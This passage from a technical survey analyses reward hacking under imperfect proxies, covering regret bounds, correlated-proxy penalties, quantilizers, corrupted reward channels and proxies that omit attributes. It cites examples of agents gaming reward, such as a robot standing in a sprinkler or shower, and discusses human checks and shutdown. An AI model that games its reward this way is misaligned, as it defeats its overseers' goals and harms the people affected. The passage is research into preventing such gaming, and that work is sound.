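The bound holds with equality in an extreme case. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on an event of probability one in a million, where it is 100 too high. The mean squared error is $10^{-6} \times 100^2 = 0.01$, so $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$. A policy that always chooses the event multiplies its probability by a million, which makes $1 + \chi^2$ equal to $10^{-6} \times 10^{12} = 10^6$. The bound is then $0.1 \times \sqrt{10^6} = 100$, which is how much the proxy overrates this policy. A test on 10,000 reference outputs would miss the event 99% of the time, and the measured error would then be zero.

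For best-of-$n$, $1 + \chi^2$ is at most $n^2/(2n - 1)$, or about $n/2$. If the overrated event also has the highest proxy scores, the bound compares with the actual overestimate as follows:

| $n$ | Bound | Actual average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 70.7 | 63.2 |

The sub-Gaussian bound grows only like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, whereas this one grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$. The faster growth comes from assuming nothing about the error except its mean square.

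Aminian and colleagues use the error measure $\frac{1}{t} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tX^2}]$, which covers both models so far. It approaches the mean squared error as $t$ goes to zero and the largest squared error as $t$ goes to infinity. In the one-in-a-million example, its square root is 0.1 at $t = 0$ but already 93 at $t = 0.01$. Assuming that this measure is small can therefore be almost as demanding as limiting every error.

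### Coverage

The quantity $C(\pi) = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ measures how poorly the reference distribution $\pi_0$ covers a policy's choices. It is 1 for the reference policy and $1/p$ for a policy that always picks an option with probability $p$ under $\pi_0$.

Coverage matters for the policy that developers end up with and also for the best policy they could have found. Let $\pi$ have an expected proxy score at least as high as that of the truly best policy $\pi^*$. Then

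$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[X] \le \varepsilon_2\left(\sqrt{C(\pi)} + \sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the regret, the true utility lost by using $\pi$ instead of the best policy. The $C(\pi)$ term accounts for bad options the proxy overrates, and the $C(\pi^*)$ term accounts for good options it underrates. If both coverage values are 1, the bound is $2\varepsilon_2$, which has the same form as the bound for a uniform error.

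With finitely many options, a small enough average error implies a small error on every option. An option with probability $p$ and error $X$ contributes $pX^2$ to the mean square, so its error is at most $\varepsilon_2/\sqrt{p}$. If every option has a probability of at least one in a million, the largest error is at most $1000\,\varepsilon_2$, and guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon_2 \le 0.00005$. This approach is impractical for language models. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so the same guarantee would require $\varepsilon_2$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

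Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this mismatch for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. They find that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy.

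### A regret bound for reweighted samples

Hsu and colleagues give a regret bound for methods that draw responses from the reference policy and select among them with weights based on the proxy score. Apart from a term for the finite number of samples, the regret of the resulting policy $\pi$ is at most

$$\sqrt{C(\pi^*) - 1}\,\left(\varepsilon_2 + \|U\|\right) + \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2 - \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\right),$$

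where $\|U\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U^2]}$. The part that developers can control is the balance between the last two terms. Stronger selection raises the proxy score but worsens the coverage of $\pi$, which allows more of the score to be error.

The bound can be far too high. Suppose the proxy is perfect, 99% of responses are worth 0.9, and the other 1% are worth 1. Always choosing the best response has no regret, and no policy can lose more than 0.1, but the bound is about 8.9. Most of the bound comes from the average score, which is the same for every policy. Replacing $\|U\|$ with the standard deviation of $U$ gives a valid bound that is zero in this example.

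The paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many scores are near the maximum of 1. In its model, the share of responses scoring above 0.9 is $0.1^{1/\kappa}$, which is 56% for $\kappa = 4$ (a heavy tail) and 0.01% for $\kappa = 1/4$ (a light tail). The paper recommends aggressive, exponential weights for light tails and cautious, linear weights for heavy ones. A reader who takes "heavy tail" in the usual sense could apply this advice backward.

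The recommendation for light tails also comes from an approximation that holds the temperature of the weights fixed while $\kappa$ becomes small. The approximation doesn't cover best-of-$n$, where the temperature is zero. If top scores are rare, selecting only them gives poor coverage, so even a small root-mean-square error permits a large overestimate.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the error through the proxy's correlation with the true reward. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if this correlation is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions encountered by a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

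Requiring a positive correlation excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy is a natural threshold because developers whose optimized policy falls below it would have been better off not optimizing. The three-output example from the start fits the definition, since its proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true utility, but fully maximizing the proxy lowers true utility from 0.74 to 0.40.

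Their guarantee uses gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Let $G_U$ and $G_V$ be the gains in expected proxy score and true utility, each divided by its own standard deviation. Then

$$G_V \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right).$$

To prove it, we standardize $U$ and $V$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 and consider the remainder $W = U - rV$. Under the base policy, $W$ has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$. That mean equals $G_U - rG_V$, and rearranging gives the result.

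In the three-output example, the guarantee is fairly close to the actual outcome:

| Policy | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed $V$ | Actual $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $U > 0.60$ | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Always $z_1$ | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Always $z_3$ | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The largest gain that the formula can guarantee is $\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The coefficient of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises from 0.27 at $r = 0.5$ to 0.63 at $r = 0.9$, so a better proxy gives a larger guarantee. The factor $1/r$ is larger for a poor proxy, but so is the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues say at one point that the bound decreases with $r$, but their lemma gives this increasing coefficient.

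The formula may also guarantee no gain for any policy, even when some policy improves both proxy and true reward. Such cases exist for every $r$ between 0 and 1. Developers who maximize the guaranteed gain can always keep the base policy, so they avoid reward hacking but may make no progress.

The formula requires the correct $r$, which can be hard to estimate when errors are rare. If $V$ has variance 1 and is independent of the error in the one-in-a-million example, the true correlation is 0.995. In a sample without the event, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty would be zero. The correct penalty for a policy that always chooses the event is about 100 standard deviations.

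### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the guarantee into a training objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_U\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

One approach measures the divergence between policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Standard RLHF penalizes only differences in actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but they can differ over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy took similar actions but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

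They compared the penalties in five environments. The pandemic proxy leaves out political costs, and the glucose proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of patient health. In the gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes gets a high proxy score for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. For RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for true reward. These are median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

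| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

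Without a penalty, optimization did worse than the base policy everywhere. The penalty on states and actions recovered most of the possible gain for glucose but little of it for the pandemic. Most of the advantage came from including states in the penalty. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less. A KL penalty on states alone did best in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24. In RLHF, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

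Each entry with a penalty uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers normally can't observe. The chi-squared and occupancy penalties also seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice.

### Quantilizers

In another model, $V = U - c$, where the cost $c$ is unknown but never negative, and its expected value for a random choice from the reference distribution is limited. A developer might believe, for instance, that people's ordinary actions rarely cause disasters, without being able to list the disasters.

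Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for this case. It ranks options by $U$ and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution. This is the threshold model of optimization, with the threshold set by the share of options that pass. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the reference distribution consists of actions that human traders might take, strategies that cause crashes are rare in it.

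The guarantee takes one line. A quantilizer makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c] = \sum_y P_q(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. In the one-in-a-million example, the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.0001, so a 1% quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 0.01. A maximizer that finds the event incurs a cost of 100.

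No policy with the same protection as a quantilizer achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a policy makes some option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_0$, a cost that falls only on that option breaks the guarantee. Protection against every possible cost function therefore requires $P(y) \le \pi_0(y)/q$ for every option. Within that limit, a policy maximizes its expected score by raising the highest-scoring options to their maximum probability first, as a quantilizer does. Best-of-10 also makes no option more than 10 times as likely, but it doesn't raise all of the highest-scoring options to that limit. With normally distributed scores, its expected score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a 10% quantilizer.

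The price is the proxy score given up by not selecting harder. Suppose $U$ is standard normal under the reference distribution and the expected cost there is at most 0.01:

| Fraction $q$ | Expected $U$ | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

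As the selected fraction shrinks below the top 2.6%, the possible cost grows faster than the score. The best fraction depends on the expected cost under the reference distribution, so developers need at least a rough upper limit on that expected cost.

### Where the quantilizer guarantee fails

The guarantee limits expected cost to a multiple of the reference distribution's expected cost, so it is weak if that cost is already high. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large costs and benefits may cancel out under the reference distribution, but a quantilizer can increase the costs without increasing the benefits.

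Repeated choices are another weakness. A system that picks each of 100 tokens from the top half of the distribution can make a response $2^{100}$ times as likely, or about $10^{30}$. Expected cost still at most doubles if costs add up from step to step, but that limit no longer holds if the harm comes from a particular sequence as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends quantilization to tasks with many steps under a similar additive assumption and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

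Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens if the proxy can also underrate options. Suppose its average error under the reference distribution is at most $k$ and it underrates no option by more than $c$. The guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[U] - \frac{k + (1 - q)\,c}{q}.$$

With $k = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$, the possible loss is 0.1 if the proxy never underrates anything and 9.1 if it can underrate options by 1. The loss is larger in the second case because underestimates on some options can offset large overestimates on others, keeping the average error small. If errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the reference distribution has any guarantee. If overestimates have a limit but underestimates don't, Carey shows that either full maximization or copying gives the best guarantee.

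Carey also tested quantilizers that imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In all three, an agent trained directly on the proxy scored well on it but poorly on the true objective, where the quantilizers did better. A 1% quantilizer also clearly outperformed imitating all the demonstrations on a hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than such imitation on a car-driving task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. It had 380 demonstrations, so imitating the top tenth leaves only 38 games to learn from, and the theory does not account for this loss of data.

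A quantilizer keeps the highest scores because its error model doesn't treat them as less reliable than others. The forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that discarding the top scores as well can be optimal if the proxy is assumed to get worse quickly enough. In the one-in-a-million example, if the overrated event has the highest scores, discarding the top millionth removes all the error.

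### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt and colleagues model environments in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its regret in the worst environment that the assumptions allow, as if an adversary had chosen the errors.

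"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that learning is impossible without assumptions about the true reward or its corruption. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and a different corruption function produces the same observations. To the robot, a world in which the shower is corrupt looks the same as one in which the shower is truly good and baking cakes only appears to be. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If the agent earns 0.8 per step in one, it earns 0.2 in the other. When the best policy earns 1 and the worst earns 0, its regret is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the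 second. The larger of the two regrets is always at least one half.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't ensure low regret for an ordinary agent, even when Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. An agent that maximizes observed reward can end up in a corrupt state forever. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can reach 0.99 per step. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward does just as badly for almost any prior, because no data reveal to it which states are corrupt.

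### Assumptions that make learning possible

Under the same assumptions, choosing at random among good-looking states works much better. Let $f$ be the share of states that can be corrupt. The assumption about common rewards says that at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the states is truly worth $\delta$ or more, for every $\delta$. An agent that picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ gets, in the worst case, those states plus all the corrupt ones. Its expected true reward is at least

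$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1 - \delta}\right).$$

If a fraction $f$ of states are corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt f$, which limits regret to at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt f)^2$. This bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. It is the quantilizer guarantee with a uniform reference distribution over states.

Randomness helps here because a maximizer would go to the states where the errors are. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could accept a slightly lower score and choose randomly among many ways to win. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, though, if nearly every action leads to the corrupt state, so Everitt and colleagues have the agent sample from rewarding states instead.

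They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one or more goal tiles worth 0.9. All other tiles were worth 0.1, so the three thresholds they tried select exactly the same tiles. The last column gives the value of an even random choice among them:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard algorithm) | Quantilizer, $\delta$ = 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | Even random choice |
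|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer's average true reward was close to the prediction, although individual runs varied widely because each run mostly stayed on a single tile. With one goal tile, two of the three results are far too low to have come from choosing evenly among the tiles, so the agent apparently didn't sample them as the theory assumes.

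Better data can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no evidence against a corrupt state's inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state from other states, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most $m$ states distort what the agent observes, it can find a state's true reward by taking a majority vote among observations from more than $2m$ different states. Observing the reward from one state known to be safe, such as a laboratory, is also enough.

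Voting across vantage points works when the distortion depends on where the agent is. It fails if a human evaluator misjudges the same state whenever they are asked about it, because they then give the same wrong answer from every vantage point.

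## Proxies that leave out part of what matters

An evaluator who overlooks some aspect of an outcome will usually overlook it again when asked again. The resulting error depends on which attributes the proxy counts, not on chance. If the omitted attributes compete with the counted ones for resources, optimizing the proxy eventually takes too much from the omitted ones, and true utility can fall below its starting level.

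### One budget, two attributes

Suppose a school divides one unit of teaching time between a tested subject, which gets $a$, and an untested one, which gets $b = 1 - a$. Both matter equally and have diminishing returns, so let the true value be $V = \sqrt a + \sqrt b$. The proxy is the test result, $U = \sqrt a$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $U$ | $V$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.89 |
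| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Moving a little time from the untested subject to the tested one adds value at the rate $1/(2\sqrt a)$ and removes it at the rate $1/(2\sqrt b)$. True utility $V$ therefore rises until $a = 0.5$ and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. The proxy's error is $-\sqrt b$, which is zero at $a = 1$, where $V$ is at its lowest.

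A test on existing schools could easily miss the problem. If every school has $a$ below 0.5, the proxy ranks every pair of them correctly.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends this picture to any number of attributes. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and $V$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$ and no attribute is below its own minimum. The cost function $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. Starting from an initial state, an agent moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

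Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a counted one.

That final state need not be bad. For Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that, for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $V(s) \ge u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change to the state in any direction makes it infeasible or brings its true utility below $u$. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, true utility ends at or below $u$ if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimized in a way that keeps returning $V$ to some fixed level or above.

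Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal value divided by its marginal cost. Compactness follows if $V$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, marginal costs stay above some positive number, and each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero without ever increasing as the attribute grows.

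Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximizing a proxy does harm and gives an example that shows what the theorem promises. There are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with $V = x + y$, a proxy equal to $x$, and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible state has $x = y \approx 3.32$ and $V \approx 6.64$. Where full optimization ends depends on how low $y$ can go:

| Minimum of $y$ | Final $U$ | Final $V$ |
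|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When $y$ is below about −5, reducing it by another unit lowers true utility by a full unit and raises the proxy by almost nothing. An optimizer still reduces $y$, because the proxy omits $y$ and any increase in the proxy, however small, is an improvement by that measure.

### Whether the premises hold

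*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort toward tasks that are easy to measure. In the adapted model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality and puts too little into those its evaluators don't measure. Every dimension uses up part of that budget, but real dimensions sometimes support each other, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang note that such links reduce the distortion.

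Wang and Huang measure the loss against the best possible allocation. Their agent partly shares the designers' goals, and the loss can be small. In the school example, an agent that gives the untested subject half its proper weight chooses $a = 0.8$. This achieves 95% of the best possible $V$, the same $V$ as a starting allocation of $a = 0.2$.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds a dimension of quality. If every pair interacts, ten tools have at least 55 dimensions and a hundred have at least 5,050, so evaluators who cover a fixed number of dimensions per tool cover a shrinking share of the total. But the loss depends on both how many dimensions go uncovered and how much they matter, and the proof does not establish that covering a smaller share means a larger loss.

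Competition between attributes does not always make a proxy harmful. In another of Neth's examples, $x$ and $y$ compete under the constraint $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility, because a unit of $y$ is always worth more than the unit of $x$ it replaces.

Unlimited harm requires an omitted attribute that can become arbitrarily bad, and many attributes cannot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best feasible state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only the first two sets those to 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. This is a real loss if the system starts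 in a good state, but it is limited because the squares of negative values also count toward the 100. The example therefore violates the assumption that the constrained quantity always increases with each attribute, and it does not show the unlimited harm of Theorem 2.

Neth objects that compactness also excludes any $V$ with a lower limit. If $V$ cannot fall below some level, the set of states at or above that level contains every state with $C(s) \le 0$ and is unbounded. For example, passing $x + y$ through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so optimization goes wrong in the same way, but the theorem no longer applies. Neth prefers a condition called Balance, based on the idea that the best feasible states do not have every omitted attribute at its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, Balance implies that full optimization misses the best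 state, but not that the result is worse than the start.

Whether optimization raises or lowers $V$ depends on the starting point. In the example with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and a minimum of zero, optimization raises $V$ from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at $(2, 2)$, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at $(3, 3)$. Incomplete proxies are therefore most dangerous where people have already balanced the things they care about reasonably well, and least dangerous where resources are being wasted.

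### Counting everything with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it trades them off badly. Suppose the school adopts $U = 2a + b$, which rewards time spent on either subject. Moving time to the tested subject always raises this proxy, so full optimization still leads to $a = 1$. The proxy $\sqrt a + \tfrac12 \sqrt b$ gives the untested subject the same relative weight but has diminishing returns, so full optimization leads to $a = 0.8$.

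*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for bounded feasible sets. For every state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some continuous proxy that increases in every attribute has its maximum there. If any such state is bad, a proxy can therefore lead to it even while rewarding every attribute. For instance, a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

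A proxy that counts everything that matters at least avoids waste. In the school example, it always leads to a $V$ of at least 1, whereas leaving all the time unused would give zero. Cross and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that bad proxies exist. How often training produces one depends on a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

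Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a remedy that requires the agent to leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. Designers can then define the proxy as $V$ with those attributes held fixed, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the school example, this forbids any change from $a = 0.2$ because the school has no spare time. If the school had been wasting 30% of its time, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the agent could use that time to raise $V$ from 1.15 to 1.41. In practice, it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Existing methods try to limit changes to the world as a whole.

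Another remedy is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because before the first check the agent might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. So the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as far as raising the counted ones requires. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, small efficient steps that raise the proxy also raise $V$. At $a = 0.2$ the tested subject has a sensitivity of 1.12 and the untested one 0.56, so test results are the right proxy at first. The sensitivities are equal at $a = 0.5$, where the person should stop the agent. The agent must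 also change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. If it moves $a$ from 0.2 to 1 between two checks, it does the harm before the person can stop it.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest fixed. If $V$ is concave and $C$ is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state.

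The remedy still requires someone to know which attributes are most and least sensitive, including those left out of the current proxy. It works when people know what they value but cannot put it all into one objective, but they cannot rank an attribute they have overlooked entirely.

### The proxy as a short message

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe omission in terms of information. The designers know $V$, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and send the agent a message about $V$. The agent builds $U$ from the message, learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected $U$. A fixed-length message must be at least $I(V; U)$ bits long, where $I(V; U)$ is the mutual information between $V$ and $U$ in bits.

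Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value $v_0$ is the best expected true utility of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or $V$. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\bar v$ is the best expected true utility from optimizing, with full knowledge of the environment, a reward function that contains no information about $V$. For example, a very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that $\bar v$ is near zero and $v_0$ is well above it, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $v^\dagger$ between the two.

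Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum information needed for a proxy that is safe under full optimization:

$$I(V; U) \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v^\dagger \log_2 \frac{v^\dagger}{w} + (1 - v^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - v^\dagger}{1 - w}\right], \qquad w = \bar v + \frac{\bar\sigma}{2}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true utility when the agent optimizes the uninformative reward. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities.

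The bracket measures how hard it is to identify safe outcomes. The factor $1/p$ accounts for the need to list alternatives, because the designers write the message before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, a list of safe outcomes needs about a million entries before it is likely to include a reachable one.

Suppose each outcome is worth either 0 or 1, and one in a million is worth 1. The proof then allows $w$ to be one in a million. With $v^\dagger = 0.5$, the bracket is about 9 bits, so if $p$ is also one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the proxy needs at least 1.1 terabytes.

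Marklund and colleagues suggest that much larger amounts of information are needed for an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket includes only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits, however long a full description would be. Picking out a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

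### Limited optimization can still help

Their Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However small the limit on the message, some proxy within that limit gives expected true utility above $v_0$ at some strength of optimization. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out.

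To prove this, Marklund and colleagues use the proxy $U = \eta V + \text{noise}$, where the noise is standard normal and independent of $V$. A small enough $\eta$ makes the information as small as required. As optimization begins, expected true utility rises at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance of true utility among the uninformed policies, which is positive. If Theorem 1's assumptions also hold and the message is shorter than the theorem requires, fully optimizing the same proxy is catastrophic.

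The theorem gives no minimum gain and does not show that every short message helps. The limit on "capability" is also a penalty on changing policy, so it could restrain a highly capable agent.

### What the information bound assumes

The least realistic assumption in Theorem 1 is that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells that share the same utility, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching the easiest cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments.

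The argument depends heavily on how strongly outcomes in the same cell tend to be reachable together. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The agent can then reach the cell 63% of the time, and if one cell in a million is safe, the requirement falls from 9 million bits to about 14. If the outcomes in a cell are always reachable together, the requirement stays at 9 million bits.

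The model also requires true utility to be independent of which distributions of outcomes the agent can produce. But the contemporary value is high because doing little usually leaves the world in an acceptable state. A short message that rewards outcomes resembling the present might therefore identify many safe and reachable outcomes at once, a possibility that the independence requirement excludes.

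Finally, the designers send the message once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect better results from an agent that keeps learning about preferences and asks about outcomes it is unsure of. The designers would then not need a list that covers every possible environment in advance, much as updating the proxy removes that need in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

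### How omission differs from noise

Selecting for high scores is never worse than choosing at random when the proxy's error is independent noise, even heavy-tailed noise, but it can leave true utility below its starting level when the proxy omits an attribute that matters. The loss depends on how far that attribute can fall and how much people value what is lost.

A lighter tail does not prevent this. In the school example the error always lies between −1 and 0, so it is sub-Gaussian under any reference distribution, yet optimization still lowers $V$ from 1.41 to 1.00. Maier and colleagues argue that a proxy's error probably has a heavy tail because it can grow along any attribute the proxy leaves unconstrained. Leaving out an attribute does allow very large errors, but whether the tail is heavy depends on how often those errors occur under the reference distribution. If people's ordinary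 choices keep every attribute near a sensible level, the measured errors will be small and light-tailed until an optimizer moves away from those choices.

More data help only if they concern what the proxy leaves out. Averaging four noisy tests of the same subject makes the score more accurate but gives no information about the untested subject. It may even help the school reach $a = 1$. A rough measure of the untested subject helps much more. Optimizing the proxy $\sqrt a + \tfrac12 \sqrt b$, which gives that subject half its proper weight, recovers about 82% of the true utility lost when the school fully optimizes test scores instead of choosing the best split. In Marklund and colleagues' model, more data help once they cover enough of the outcomes that the agent might be able to reach.

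Noise and omission call for different checks. An independent second measurement of the same attribute can reveal noise, because it tends to be lower if noise inflated the winner's score. If the proxy omits something, the second measurement agrees with the first, and the proxy score keeps rising smoothly after true utility starts to fall, so detecting the omission requires looking at an attribute that the proxy does not count.

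## How errors in human feedback become errors in the learned function

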